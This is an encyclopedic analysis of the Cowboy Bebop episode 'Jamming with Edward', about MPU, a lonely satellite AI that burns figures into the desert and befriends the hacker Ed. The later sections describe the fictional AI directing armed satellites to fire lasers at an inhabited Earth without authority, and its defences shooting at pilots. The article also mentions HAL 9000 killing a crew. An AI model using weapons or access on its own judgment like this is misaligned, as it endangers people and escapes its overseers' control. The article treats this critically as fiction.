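# The lonely satellite in Cowboy Bebop's "Jamming with Edward"

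## The series, its ruined Earth and the making of the episode

"Jamming with Edward" is the ninth episode, or Session 9, of *Cowboy Bebop*, a Japanese animated television series that the studio Sunrise made in 1998. The series has 26 episodes of about 25 minutes, which its makers called sessions, as musicians would. The episode is about the computer of an old satellite orbiting Earth. The computer has been alone for a very long time and has started using lasers to burn enormous drawings into the desert below. The police think a hacker made the drawings and offer a reward. A child named Ed, who is a hacker but had no part in the drawings, finds the computer, talks with it and names it MPU.

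The series follows a crew of bounty hunters around the solar system in 2071. It borrows from Westerns, film noir and pulp crime stories. Most episodes are self-contained, and a viewer can follow Session 9 without having seen the other 25, but the series explains little. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Cowboy Bebop*, the series director, Shinichirō Watanabe, conceived every scene as if the audience were watching an ordinary pulp show made in that future, and so left out whatever the characters would already know. In the first few minutes of Session 9, for example, rocks fall from the sky on Ed, and a newcomer has to work out why.

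### Earth after the gate accident

In 2071, people travel around the solar system through hyperspace gateways, which are shortcuts between distant points in space. Decades earlier, a gateway near Earth exploded and broke up part of the Moon. The rubble has circled Earth and fallen on it ever since. According to VoiceTube, the bombardment killed a large part of the population, many survivors left for the inner planets, the asteroids and the moons of Jupiter, and Mars became the new centre of human life.

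SF Encyclopedia and VoiceTube both date the accident to 2022, forty-nine years before the story. Two other sessions are roughly consistent with that date. In Session 14, the crew hunts a programmer who planned his revenge on the gateway company fifty years earlier, after it sacked him for pointing out defects. Summaries of Session 6, in which the explosion has stopped a boy from ageing, give the time since the explosion only as "over 30 years", which also allows for 2022.

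Nerdist's *COWBOY BEBOP Episode Guide #9* attributes Earth's ruined state to a nuclear war, which looks like a mistake. In the plot summary on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Jamming With Edward*, MPU itself says the gate accident destroyed the landscape.

Madeline Ashby, who rewatched the series for Reactor, writes that rock showers are part of the weather forecast. In her account, Ed hears a forecast of clear skies, and then a shower hits. The A.V. Club's *Cowboy Bebop* instead reports that the stated chance of rocks jumps from 20 per cent to 90 just after one has landed next to Ed. The view then widens to show a smoking hole in the ground, with long-ruined tower blocks around it and a hundred or so small fires. Most of Earth's remaining civilisation is underground, but Ed lives on the surface and shelters where she can, in places like old parking garages.

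In this episode, Earth still has a government and a police force, and the crew's ship lands there without any trouble, so SF Encyclopedia's description of the planet as off-limits is too strong. According to Fandom, Ed first spots the ship on a list of scheduled arrivals, which says it is coming for a vacation. "Off-limits" is closer to how people elsewhere feel about Earth. The A.V. Club quotes one crew member saying that nothing made on Earth is any good, and another crew member finds Earthlings weird. The colonies have given up on the planet and the old machines orbiting it.

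### The bounty system and the crew

The Inter Solar System Police can't handle all the crime in the colonies, so they license private hunters, nicknamed cowboys, and pay them a reward for each wanted person they bring in alive. The hunters learn who is worth chasing from the television programme *Big Shot*. Rewards are in woolongs, each worth roughly one Japanese yen according to VoiceTube.

The reward for the supposed satellite hacker is eight million. That is a good bounty by the crew's standards, since they collect 1.5 million in Session 8, according to Fandom's episode list. But it would cover only a small part of one member's debts, which exceed 300 million. Ed, who has been following the crew's exploits, knows they rarely collect anything.

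They live on a spaceship called the Bebop. At the start of Session 9 there are four of them:

- Spike Spiegel is a former killer for a crime syndicate, the Red Dragon, who faked his own death to get out. He flies a small armed ship, the Swordfish II, and is easily bored.
- Jet Black owns the Bebop. He is a former policeman with an artificial arm and a taste for bonsai trees.
- Faye Valentine gambles, runs cons and owes the 300 million. She spent 54 years frozen after an accident and woke with no memory of her life before it. The viewer doesn't know this yet, so when Jet remarks in Session 9 that you can't tell a woman's age by looking, the line passes for an ordinary jibe.
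- Ein is a Welsh corgi and an escaped laboratory animal, a "data dog" with greatly enhanced intelligence. When Ed breaks into the ship's computer, only Ein notices.

Ed is the fifth and last member to join the Bebop's crew. She gave herself her full name, Edward Wong Hau Pepelu Tivrusky IV, and other people on Earth know her by reputation as Radical Edward. Nerdist points out how odd her late entrance is in such a short series. The opening titles had shown her every week, but she did not appear in the first eight sessions.

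### The makers

Dai Satō wrote the script and Ikurō Satō directed the episode. Watanabe drew the storyboard, which sketches each shot before animation begins, so much of how the satellite and Ed look on screen presumably comes from him. Yoko Kanno composed the music. Fandom also credits Takahiro Komori as animation director and Masami Goto as mechanical animation director. Aoi Tada voices Ed in Japanese.

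*Cowboy Bebop* was Dai Satō's first work in animation, as he said in a group interview with the staff, Chik's *The Crew of Cowboy Bebop, 20 Years Later* (2018), where he guessed that he had been 28 at the time. Before that he was a techno DJ, and in a joint interview with Watanabe for Otaku USA he compared the director's mixing of genres to a DJ's mixing of old and new records. Watanabe said in the same interview that Satō was much better at goofball comedy than at serious stories, despite what his credits might suggest. Satō's "Jamming with Edward" has both, placing a machine's loneliness inside what is mostly a farce.

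He wrote three sessions, all involving computers or networks. In Session 14, "Bohemian Rhapsody", the vengeful programmer turns out to be a senile old man who only wants to finish a game of online chess with Ed. Both this session and "Jamming with Edward" feature an isolated mind that the crew hunts as a criminal and Ed reaches through a network. The later "Brain Scratch" is about a cult that works through television and the net.

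Dai Satō does not explain how Session 9 came about in his interviews with Chik or Otaku USA, or in two others that he gave in English translation in 2017, though he may have done so elsewhere. When Chik asked for his favourites, he chose the two-part "Jupiter Jazz", which Keiko Nobumoto wrote. Bridges and Chapman (2017), in *Dai Sato*, asked which of his own scripts he liked best, and his pick from his work with Watanabe was an episode about graffiti from a later series, *Samurai Champloo*. Graffiti is similar to the satellite's drawings on the ground, but he didn't make the connection.

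In Yatta-Tachi's *Hi, I'm Dai Sato, Screenwriter*, Sato said that he wanted to write about talking with an artificial intelligence or an alien, perhaps with a character who falls in love with an AI, and that he had never worked on anything like that. Taken literally, that overlooks MPU, though he may have had only the love story in mind.

The makers have talked much more about Ed. *Designing the Characters of 'Cowboy Bebop'*, by Animation Obsessive, recounts that Ed was a boy hacker in the first plans. Watanabe then decided to base the character on Kanno, who had worked with him on the earlier series *Macross Plus* and used to roll about on the floor and make strange noises during production. The character designer, Toshihiro Kawamoto, knew Kanno only as an orchestra conductor, so the instruction made no sense to him. He drew a cat-like genius and turned the boy into a girl. He had time for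 the change only because Ed was not due to appear until the ninth episode.

The producer, Masahiko Minami, gave Akadot a different account. He said the staff had planned two characters, a little girl who was probably an alien and a boy who was a whizz-kid hacker, and merged them because they saw no reason to keep both. Both accounts could be true of different moments in the planning. Minami's is more relevant to Session 9 because he also explained the character's purpose. Many adults in Japan still could not bring themselves to go near a computer, he said, while for children in the world of *Cowboy Bebop* it would be an ordinary tool or toy. Ed approaches MPU the same way, with none of those adults' wariness.

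### First broadcasts

TV Tokyo first showed "Jamming with Edward" on 1 May 1998, in a run that left out more than half of the series. SF Encyclopedia describes the run as 12 relatively tame episodes, of which this was the fifth. The run ended with a special made of old clips and commentary from the characters. According to Fandom's *7 Things You Still Don't Know About 'Cowboy Bebop'*, the special closed by promising that viewers would see the "real" *Cowboy Bebop* some day. The satellite channel Wowow began showing all 26 sessions in October 1998 and reached "Jamming with Edward", Session 9, on 18 December.

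Guides disagree about the air date because the series had two Japanese runs. The fan page *Session #9* has 1 May, while The A.V. Club gives 18 December as the original airing. Fandom's episode list also puts the Wowow showings of neighbouring sessions a day later than other lists do, perhaps because the programme aired after midnight. In the United States, Adult Swim, Cartoon Network's block for older viewers, showed the episode on 1 October 2001.

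The order of broadcast made some difference to what audiences understood. Session 6, "Sympathy for the Devil", describes the gateway explosion, but TV Tokyo never showed it. Adult Swim delayed it until 17 December 2001 because the network thought its violence unsuitable so soon after the attacks of 11 September. The first audiences in Japan and the United States therefore saw the ruined Earth of Session 9 without having seen Session 6. Only Wowow's viewers saw the two episodes in order, three weeks apart.

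### The title

Many of the sessions take their titles from songs or records. *Jamming with Edward!* is a 1972 album by members of the Rolling Stones with the guitarist Ry Cooder and the pianist Nicky Hopkins. It came out of a chance recording session, which *Jamming With Edward*, a listener's review by supersoul, places on a night in April 1969, when the band was recording *Let It Bleed* and Keith Richards had not turned up. "Edward" was Hopkins, according to Fandom.

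The episode's title can be read as a pun. Musicians jam when they improvise together, but to jam a signal is to block it, as the police do to Ed just as she and MPU are getting to know each other. Reactor and Fandom both mention the jammed signal without explaining the pun, but the writers very likely intended it. It isn't a translator's addition, because the Japanese title is the English phrase in Japanese syllables, *Jamingu Wizu Edowādo*.

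### The plot in outline

Lasers from orbit burn huge figures into South America. The authorities on Earth blame a hacker and offer a bounty of eight million woolongs. Spike thinks hackers are boring, so Jet and Faye take up the hunt without him. Everyone Jet asks has heard of Radical Edward, but their descriptions all differ.

Meanwhile, Ed looks for the culprit herself. She gets into the satellite and finds that its own computer, not a hacker, made the drawings. The computer has been lonely since the gate accident, and Ed names it MPU. After the police cut her off, she contacts the Bebop and offers to help catch MPU in return for a favour, which Faye promises.

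Armed satellites near it fire on approaching craft. Spike, now interested, flies up to it while Faye draws their fire, and he connects a cable through which Ed copies MPU. The police then refuse to pay because bounties are only for living things. The crew tries to leave Earth without keeping Faye's promise of a favour to Ed, who wanted a place on board. Ed takes control of the Bebop from the ground and brings it back.

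## What the satellite is, what it draws and why

### MPU's history

MPU has been in orbit for at least fifty years when Ed finds it. The fullest account of those years is its page on the Cowboy Bebop Wiki, a fan site on Fandom. According to that page, MPU began before 2021 as the control program of a US military satellite in a network of attack satellites. The military gave it enough autonomy to work without a connection to Earth.

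The military intended MPU to be autonomous, but it didn't intend the satellite to become intelligent, which happened without anyone noticing. MPU looked down at the large figures people had made on the ground in various parts of the world, and it enjoyed having them there. A satellite doesn't need to like anything to run itself, so its makers had no obvious reason to check whether MPU did.

MPU and many other satellites survived the gate accident, but the rock showers destroyed most of the figures. MPU's access codes later went missing. Official records listed it as a weather satellite, so people largely ignored it.

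Two reviewers, in Nerdist and in the blog post *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* (2011), also report that MPU tells Ed about the figures it used to see, but the American origin, the planned autonomy and the unnoticed intelligence appear only on the wiki, which quotes no dialogue for them. These details fit the plot well, but a fan may have invented some of them to fill gaps.

The evidence for the lost codes is stronger, because a news programme in the episode mentions them. The A.V. Club quotes the programme's expert as saying that "the access code to that satellite has been long lost." Without the code, nobody on the ground can give MPU an order or shut it down in the normal way. Ed has to break in through a server called the Outernet, which she does with a rhyme: "Satellite from days of old, lead me to your access code!" Once inside, according to the Cowboy Bebop Wiki's episode summary, she discovers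 that nobody has hacked the satellite before. Madeline Ashby writes in her rewatch for Reactor that the missing codes are also why the crew later has to fly up and connect a cable by hand.

The expert's remark is a problem for the police's theory, since a hacker would have needed a way into a machine that its own operators could no longer use. The police still blame a hacker. On another programme, a psychic called Yuri Kellerman blames aliens, and adds that if a hacker did do it, aliens may have planted the idea. In all of these theories, someone outside the satellite is telling it what to do.

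### What kind of satellite it is

Writers on the episode disagree about MPU's original job. The wiki says it was a military satellite officially listed as a weather satellite. Overthinking It's *Ganymede Elegy* (2009), a review of the next episode that looks back at this one, calls it a communications satellite. The A.V. Club similarly describes a program designed to connect other satellites and then people all around the Earth. In Ashby's account, the satellites belong to a network of supercomputers that links the underground settlements on Earth with the colonies, so people can still call their families despite the falling moon rock.

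In the lines that reviewers quote directly, MPU introduces itself only as the central processing unit of artificial satellite D-135, and the news expert just says "that satellite". The best clue to what kind of satellite it is comes from Ed's advice to Spike during the capture. The wiki's episode summary paraphrases Ed as telling him to stay close to MPU because the attack satellites won't risk hitting the weather satellite. If the paraphrase is accurate, the characters themselves call it a weather satellite.

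The weather and military labels can both be right. There would be no reason to place an ordinary weather satellite among armed ones, let alone give it command of them, and a military origin would explain both. The weather label might have been a cover story from the start, or a clerk might have reclassified the satellite later, but the wiki doesn't specify which.

"Communications satellite" fits less well. The A.V. Club calls the satellite defunct, but the network in Ashby's account still seems to carry calls, so she may be describing the wider system that Earth's hackers like to break into rather than MPU's own job. A satellite that only relays messages also doesn't need to observe the ground. MPU remembers the old figures well enough to copy them, so it must have had good cameras or similar instruments, as a weather satellite would.

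The A.V. Club finds "the greatest irony" in the loneliness of a program whose purpose was to connect people. If MPU was part of a weapons network, most of that irony would be lost, because its makers would have designed it to operate alone and never meant it to connect anybody.

### The figures on the ground

The episode shows the drawing before the viewer knows anything about MPU. The satellite, seen as a red eye, says that it is alone. It contacts several nearby satellites, which rotate into position one after another. Together they fire red beams through the atmosphere, briefly raking an empty desert. When the dust clears, there are drawings many acres wide. Ashby lists coyotes, spiders and men with their arms spread "like they're shouting for help."

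Ashby, the wiki and *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* all describe a group of satellites firing under MPU's command. The fan page *Session #9* simplifies this, crediting the drawings to a single satellite armed with lasers. *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* places the drawings in barren parts of South America.

According to the wiki, the figures are copies of real ones from three places:

- The Nazca lines are in the desert of southern Peru. People made them roughly two thousand years ago, mostly by clearing away dark stones to expose the paler ground underneath. They include a spider, a monkey, several birds and an animal that is usually called a dog, which may be Ashby's coyote.
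- The Uffington White Horse is a chalk figure about 110 metres long on a hillside in Oxfordshire, England. It is around three thousand years old.
- The Long Man of Wilmington is the outline of a standing person, about 70 metres tall, on a hill in Sussex. He holds a long staff in each hand, with his arms out to the sides, so he may be one of the men who looked to Ashby as if they were calling for help. He is probably only four or five hundred years old.

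The wiki also reports that MPU claims to be recreating the figures within a 2% margin of error. No other account of the episode mentions the number, so it is best treated as one fan's note. It also isn't clear what the 2% refers to. If it applies to length, a copy of the White Horse would be off by about two metres at most, which would be impressive for a drawing done from orbit and from memory. It can't apply to location if MPU drew the English figures in South America too.

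The psychic's theory on the news has a real counterpart in Erich von Däniken's best-seller *Chariots of the Gods?* (1968), which linked the Nazca lines to visitors from space, partly because the figures are much easier to see from the air. Archaeologists look instead at how the figures relate to their surroundings on the ground. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, Masato Sakai of Yamagata University and colleagues reported 303 newly found Nazca figures, which nearly doubled the known total, and compared the locations of different types. Small figures, about 9 metres across on average, mostly show people, severed heads and domesticated animals. They sit beside winding footpaths, where individuals or small groups could see them as they walked past. The famous large figures average about 90 metres and mostly show wild animals. They lie close to a network of straight lines and trapezoids, and the team thinks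 whole communities used them in rituals.

On this view, people at Nazca made the figures for one another and not for MPU, although it could see the large ones better than anyone who walked among them.

### Restoration or company

MPU gives one of the episode's two reasons for the drawings when it talks with Ed. *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* paraphrases MPU as saying that Earth used to be beautiful and had many figures like these, that a lot of them disappeared after the explosion, and that it decided to recreate them. This reminds the reviewer of the film *WALL-E*, in which a machine is also the only one left who appreciates the Earth.

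The other reason is loneliness. MPU's first words, in Ashby's transcription, are "Here, nobody here. Always alone." At the end of the episode, Jet still can't see why a satellite would draw pictures. "That's easy," Spike tells him. "He was lonely, so he drew some friends." Spike is guessing, since he didn't hear MPU's first words, but viewers did and know he is right at least about the loneliness.

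Restoration alone leaves a few things unexplained, including why MPU started redrawing in 2071 when it could have started at any point in the half century after the accident. According to the wiki, MPU had become too lonely by then. The last of the old figures may have only recently disappeared, but none of the summaries mentions that.

If MPU really put the White Horse and the Long Man in South America, their location also shows that it wasn't repairing them. A restorer would have put the horse back on its hill in Oxfordshire. Bringing figures from two continents together in one desert is more like making a collection or gathering a group. The copies won't last, because rocks are still falling.

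MPU wanted to draw the figures it remembered and to get them right, which loneliness alone doesn't explain. A mind that only wanted faces to look at could have invented some without worrying about a 2% margin. People who miss someone usually want that particular person back, and MPU seems to feel much the same about the figures.

The two reasons make more sense as one. *Finally Edward* (2018), a blog review for the series' twentieth anniversary, argues that MPU is trying to put the Earth back as it was because it wants a connection with a lost culture, and that it was last free of loneliness when that culture existed. Nerdist similarly says that MPU wanted to see the carvings again and "just wanted friends to look at." MPU doesn't make this link itself in any of these accounts. It tells Ed about the figures, and it talks about being alone when it has no one to talk to.

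MPU may never have had company. According to the wiki's history, it worked without a connection to Earth from the beginning, and no one knew that it had a mind, so presumably no one ever talked to it as Ed does. In the accident, it may have lost only the sight of things that people had made. If so, the figures were the closest thing to friends it had ever had, and Spike's joke is almost literally true.

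MPU seems to have made the drawings for itself, since it has the best view of them. They could also be read as a call for help, particularly given Ashby's description of the men, and they do end up bringing MPU a visitor. But huge figures are a poor way to reach the people of this Earth, most of whom live underground.

Overthinking It offers a different interpretation, arguing that the episodes around this one share a pattern in which characters get past an old trauma by reliving it. For MPU the trauma is the gate accident, or perhaps the loneliness that followed. Burning figures into the ground would then repeat, on a smaller scale, what the accident did to the planet, since in both cases destruction comes down from the sky. But the reviewer offers this as one option among several and admits that another of the episodes doesn't fit the pattern very well. MPU's own words are much stronger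 evidence of what it wants.

The two reasons also imply rather different minds. To restore the figures, MPU needs a memory that goes back decades, a way to compare the planet with that memory, and the ability to make and carry out a plan that nobody gave it. It doesn't strictly need feelings, since an ordinary program could store a picture of the ground, detect that the ground no longer matched and correct the difference to within 2%. MPU's remark that the Earth was beautiful goes beyond such a program, if MPU meant it.

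To be lonely, MPU also needs some idea of itself and of others, and has to mind that the others are missing. It must be able to tell company from activity, too. It is surrounded by satellites that it can make turn and fire together, yet it says that nobody is there, apparently because machines that only obey don't count as company. Netflix's summary of the episode calls MPU "an artificial intelligence with real feelings."

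MPU says the words "always alone" in an empty orbit before Ed has found it, when it has no one to impress and nothing to gain. That removes one common reason to suspect the words are insincere, though a program might still produce them without feeling anything.

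## How the episode makes a dangerous machine sympathetic

### The red eye

Session 9 opens on a glowing red eye that many viewers will know from *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where it belongs to HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer that kills all but one of the crew. Reviewers recognise the eye, though The A.V. Club calls the computer HAL 7000 and *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* calls it HAL 3000. Viewers who make the connection will expect a machine that turns on people, and within moments this one is commanding armed satellites and firing at Earth.

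Before it fires its lasers, MPU says that it is always alone, so the viewer already has some idea of what is wrong with it when the attack begins. Descriptions of its voice differ. The A.V. Club finds it "ominous", while Fandom's plot summary and the blog review *Finally Edward* both describe MPU as lamenting. A viewer could easily hear both menace and sadness in the performance of the Japanese actor, Jōji Nakata, who has a very deep voice and later played the vampire Alucard in *Hellsing*.

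MPU is pitiable within the first minute and never turns into a villain. HAL in *2001* is calm and helpful at first, then kills, and becomes pitiable only near the end, when it says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut shuts it down. *Cowboy Bebop Session 9* expresses regret that MPU doesn't greet Ed with one of HAL's polite refusals. Madeline Ashby, in her rewatch for Reactor, would like to see Ed shrug off HAL's attempts to throw her off the mission. But MPU doesn't refuse Ed anything in any of these accounts.

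### The wrong theories

The opening also gives away the culprit. The A.V. Club takes this as the makers letting the audience in on a joke, since there is no criminal to catch, "just a lonely computer with too much time on its hands." Netflix's summary says "all are stunned" to find an artificial intelligence, but the viewer already knows. With the mystery gone, the first half of the episode becomes a comedy about people who are confidently wrong.

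On television, the psychic Yuri Kellerman, a parody of the spoon-bender Uri Geller, blames aliens. According to Fandom, he also calls the bounty part of a conspiracy. A second, more sensible programme is broadcast in twelve languages, but its expert doesn't suspect the satellite either.

The crew has no better idea who the hacker is. Faye pictures a pasty, tubby geek with smelly feet, and Jet thinks she is out of touch, because hackers are everywhere these days. She looks for the antenna the hacker might have used and finds hundreds of active transmitters in the area. Meanwhile, Jet asks people on the ground about Radical Edward. One has heard that Edward is a former basketball player two metres tall, and another that Edward is a beautiful and whimsical woman. Someone else says Edward is an alien, because "That's what everyone says!"

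One of Jet's witnesses has heard, correctly, that the hacker is a child, a brat who loves horrible pranks. Jet cannot tell that this answer is better than the others, and when he sums up his findings for the crew, in the line that Fandom quotes, he mentions the basketball player and the alien but not the child.

The viewer knows better than all these people and so is inclined to side with MPU. In the same scenes, the authorities also misjudge Ed, before she and MPU have met. The police burst in on her with guns drawn because of pictures she didn't make.

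### Ed's conversation with MPU

Ed starts looking for the satellite only after she breaks into the Bebop's computer and learns, to her delight, that the crew is after her. Inside the satellite's system she finds that there has been no hacker, and then she hears a voice. According to Fandom's summary, the episode then cuts to the eyecatch, the short title card that Japanese television shows around an advertising break. The first audiences therefore waited through the advertisements with a child alone in the red-eyed machine's system. After the break, Ed and the satellite introduce themselves.

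The satellite introduces itself with a job title and a serial number. Ed replies with her full name, which she made up, and then names the satellite MPU because it's like "CPU" but neater. Nerdist gives the pronunciation as "Empew". According to the Cowboy Bebop Wiki, the letters probably stand for Main Processing Unit, but the Japanese spelling it gives, *npyū*, only represents a sound and starts with a letter that ordinary Japanese words never start with. The name is probably just a silly nickname, much like Ed's own.

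After MPU explains its drawings, Ed asks if she can draw something. This is better evidence that she sees MPU as an equal than the silly nickname she has just given it, since people give those to pets too. Earlier in the episode, when the police came for her, she took over their ship without asking, flew it around like one of her toys and wrecked it because she couldn't land anything that big. A satellite might be harder to take over, but she doesn't seem to try. She also doesn't ask MPU to stop, or whether the lasers have hurt anyone, as most adults would.

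The police jam the signal as Ed asks her question, and she loses contact. This is probably when the police look worst to the viewer, who has known since the first scene how lonely MPU is, although they are only trying to stop someone from firing lasers at the planet. The episode's last shot seems to answer Ed's question by showing a new drawing in South America of the cartoon figure that represents her on the network.

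According to Fandom's list of songs, "Cats on Mars" plays while Ed and MPU talk. Nerdist calls it Ed's theme and describes it as youthful, upbeat, electronic and weird, whereas the other characters get blues or saxophones. The tune makes the meeting seem fun to the viewer, as it presumably does to Ed, whereas tense music would have made the viewer afraid for Ed. The tune returns at the end, when Spike realises that Ed is staying on the ship.

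The friendship also has a practical side. The Mary Sue's *Cowboy Bebop Newbie Recaps*, by a first-time viewer, points out that Ed befriends the satellite and uses it as leverage to get a promise out of Faye. Soon after losing contact with MPU, Ed offers the Bebop's crew what she knows in exchange for a favour.

### What critics make of MPU

Ashby thinks MPU's drawings reflect what Ed does when she follows the Bebop, gets Faye to promise a favour and steers the ship back after the crew leaves without her. An early scene supports this. Before Ed has met any of the crew, she builds a paper model of the Bebop and flies it by remote control, making the engine noises herself. She and MPU have both made an image of the company they would like to have.

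Ed seeks out real people and can force them to take her along, while MPU draws figures that can't answer it and doesn't call anyone.

*Finally Edward* puts MPU and Ed almost at opposite poles. MPU wants a lost culture back, while Ed is at home in a world that keeps changing, and the reviewer doubts that they are compatible, however much they might like to be friends. The review also finds very little sentimentality in Ed. According to Nerdist, though, she really wants a family. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Ed wants company as much as MPU does but is far too young to remember the old Earth and has no reason to miss it. Ashby's comparison therefore holds for loneliness but not for nostalgia.

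The irony that The A.V. Club finds in MPU's loneliness works only if MPU was a communications satellite, which is doubtful. The review also compares MPU to the Tower of Babel, the biblical building project that failed when its builders could no longer understand one another. This comparison applies whatever the satellite's job was, because all the misunderstanding happens on the ground, in the twelve-language broadcast and the descriptions of Ed. But it leaves out the conversation between Ed and MPU, who understand each other easily and stop talking only because the police block the signal.

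Stokes, who reviewed the series for Overthinking It, describes MPU as outside time because it is ancient and outside society because it is isolated. The crew brings it back into both when they blast past the satellite's defences and "more or less abduct[] the AI". He groups MPU with other characters from these episodes, such as the boy in Session 6 who stopped ageing after the gateway explosion and dies because Spike restores his place in time.

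MPU's isolation ends when Ed talks to it, before all the shooting in the capture, and nobody forces that conversation on it. Stokes's own remarks about names support this. In Session 7, Spike guesses the real name of a trucker who has kept it secret, and Stokes counts this as a defeat for her, since in stories, learning someone's true name is a way to gain power over them. Ed does nearly the reverse with MPU, telling it her own name and giving it a new one, so Stokes's reading fits Spike's guess much better than this exchange.

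### Two isolated humans

Dai Satō wrote about a human in a similar situation in Session 14, "Bohemian Rhapsody". Chessmaster Hex is a 98-year-old programmer who plays online chess with Ed. According to the blog review *Bohemian Rhapsody* (2018), he was a chess genius in his youth and then spent decades developing the gateway technology that later wrecked the Earth that MPU remembers. He now lives in an asteroid scrapyard, which The Dot and Line calls a haven for those who fall through the cracks.

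Hex has a face, which makes it easier to show what Ed's company means to him. In its review of Hex's episode, The A.V. Club praises a quiet, slow sequence after the game begins, in which a smile spreads across his lips in close-up. MPU can't smile, so the viewer has to judge its mood from a few lines of dialogue, Ed's reaction and the music.

Hex has also done more to deserve a bounty, since he planned revenge and MPU never wanted any. Yet the crew treats Hex better. The Mary Sue's *Cowboy Bebop Newbie Recap* reports that Jet asks for the bounty on Hex to be lifted, for Ed's sake, although the crew will lose the money. In Session 9, Jet and Spike try to turn MPU in for the bounty. This may be partly because Ed is a stranger to them in Session 9 and one of the crew by Session 14.

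The A.V. Club's reviewer found the end of Hex's story unconvincing because that episode never shows Ed bored or in need of a chess partner. He suggests that a ball of tin foil might have amused her just as well. "Jamming with Edward" doesn't have that problem, since MPU states its need in the opening scene.

The other comparison is with Dr Londes in Session 23, "Brain Scratch", the last of Satō's three scripts. Londes leads a cult that promises to turn people's souls into data and free them from their bodies, and about a hundred suicides and disappearances follow. Everyone believes he is real, but a 13-year-old hacker in a vegetative state invented him and speaks through him, using the machinery that keeps the boy alive. In Session 9, by contrast, everyone looks for a person behind the machine and there isn't one.

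Overthinking It's *Overthinking Cowboy Bebop* calls Londes "tragically bound to his physical form". MPU is also stuck in one place and, like Londes, can affect the world only through other machines. But Londes wants other people to become like him, and some of them die, whereas MPU wants to look at pictures. MPU is the only one of Satō's three isolated minds that isn't human, and it does the least harm.

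### Reasons to doubt the sympathy

MPU has few lines, but they are well placed. It speaks before any of the main characters, and Jet and Spike are still discussing why it made the drawings after the hunt is over. In a MetaFilter rewatch thread, *Cowboy Bebop (1998)* (2014), a viewer posting as Strange Interlude was disappointed that MPU never returns after this episode, but attributed this to the series' habit of using its guest characters only once. Hex and Londes don't return either. Strange Interlude liked MPU enough to imagine Ed starting it up once a week and showing it photographs of other ancient art, "sort of like feeding a tropical fish or reptile."

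There is a better case that MPU is mainly there to introduce Ed. Gizmodo recommends the episode as the one where viewers meet her, and Nerdist calls the plot light but important for establishing her character. Once Ed has contacted the Bebop, MPU becomes little more than the object of a chase, and much of its appeal comes from how much Ed likes it. *Finally Edward*, however, says that Ed's first episode, like those of the other three, is more about the bounty than about her. A rival human hacker would have shown off her skill just as well, but by pairing her with a machine that everyone else has ignored, Satō could also show that she is kind to it in her own way.

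Stokes complains more generally that the series' science fiction ideas usually don't matter to the story. In Session 4, for example, a virus turns people into apes, but he says it might as well be Ebola, apart from the symbolism. By the same reasoning, a lonely man with stolen lasers could have replaced MPU, but then the police would have been right to look for a hacker, and most of the jokes in the first half wouldn't work.

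The episode's comedy makes it easy to forget that a machine nobody controls is firing lasers at an inhabited planet. Even the police call the resulting drawings a prank. The Dot and Line's introduction to a 2018 essay by Marley Crusch describes Earth as a shambles and all the robots as lonely, yet calls the episode one of the show's funniest.

MPU can be partly defended because it burns its figures into barren desert, most people on Earth live underground, and none of the reviews or summaries mentions anyone being hurt. The falling rocks look far more dangerous, since one shower nearly kills Ed. But some people, including Ed, still live on the surface, and these accounts don't show that MPU checked for them before it fired. It may have chosen the desert because nobody was there, or because bare ground is good to draw on.

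The attack satellites are harder to excuse because they fire at Spike and Faye, and critics differ on who is responsible. Nerdist says MPU sets them on anyone whose computers it detects. Ashby says they are designed to attack foreign bodies in that layer of orbit, and Fandom says they detect on-board computers themselves. If they act automatically, MPU isn't trying to kill anyone. But it can make them turn and fire when it wants to draw, so it might also be able to stop them. According to *Cowboy Bebop Session 9*, the satellites keep shooting while Ed reassures MPU about its future. Perhaps MPU can't override their defences, or perhaps it is frightened, but none of the accounts explains why the shooting continues.

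The new drawing at the end is charming, but it means someone has fired at Earth again. By then the police have dropped the case, and the crew is too busy complaining about Ed to notice.

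## The capture, the copy and the refused bounty

### Reaching the satellite

The police have jammed Ed's signal and nobody has the access codes, so she tells the Bebop's crew that someone must fly up to the satellite and connect a cable by hand. The attack satellites fire on any ship whose computer they detect, but a pilot normally needs the computer to steer and aim. Jet compares the job to "playing baseball without a bat." This finally interests Spike, who says, "That's the kind of stuff I like," as quoted in The A.V. Club's review.

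The Cowboy Bebop Wiki's episode summary has the fullest account of the flight. Spike puts on a spacesuit and connects port D7 of his ship to port 2 so he can fire its lasers without the computer. He then turns off the computer and engine and drifts. To stay on course, he opens and closes small airlocks, presumably because the escaping air pushes the ship the other way. Ashby recounts in Reactor that Jet advises him to go easy on the missiles because they're expensive.

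According to Nerdist, Spike wants to get close enough to hit the satellite's laser, so he probably isn't trying to destroy MPU. Ashby and the wiki say only that he fires at the satellite. An attack satellite blocks the shot at the last moment and the others activate, so Spike has to restart his ship and dodge their fire.

The blocked shot is a little odd, because Spike's computer was off and the attack satellites should have had nothing to detect. They may have other sensors, or the one that was hit may have drifted into the way. MPU may also have seen him coming and moved it, which would mean MPU was directing at least some of its own defence. It is unclear from the accounts which explanation is right.

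Faye reluctantly comes to cover Spike in her own small ship, the Redtail. Ed then points out that the attack satellites won't shoot at anything within 20 metres of MPU, because they might hit it. Faye draws their fire while Spike gets inside that range and plugs in the cable, and Ed begins the download.

### Where the copies go

Spike and Jet take a copy of MPU to the police. What happens to the original is less clear, and the accounts give three different answers:

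- It stays where it was. In *Cowboy Bebop Session 9*, Ed assures MPU during the fight that Spike will only make a copy, so it can continue to exist. Nerdist describes the same plan, in which the authorities get a copy and MPU isn't gone.
- Ed takes it. Ashby writes that Ed makes a copy for the police to catch "while she downloads the Real McCoy."
- Nobody knows. The Cowboy Bebop Wiki's page on MPU first says it is implied that MPU moved into Ed's computer and travels with the crew. Further down, the same page says its fate wasn't clear, because Ed lost her connection and no reconnection was shown.

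The wiki's doubt seems misplaced, since Spike's cable restores a connection. Of the other two answers, the first has better support because it is based on something Ed tells MPU. Downloading a program also normally leaves the original running. To move MPU, Ed would have had to erase it from the satellite afterwards, and no account mentions her doing that.

Ed may still have kept a copy. The viewer in the MetaFilter thread *Cowboy Bebop (1998)* who wanted MPU to return also thought it was "apparently copied onto Ed's computer." By the end, there could then be one MPU in orbit, one with the police and one on the Bebop. Stokes's description of the capture in Overthinking It as more or less an abduction would then not quite fit, because the original MPU would still be in orbit.

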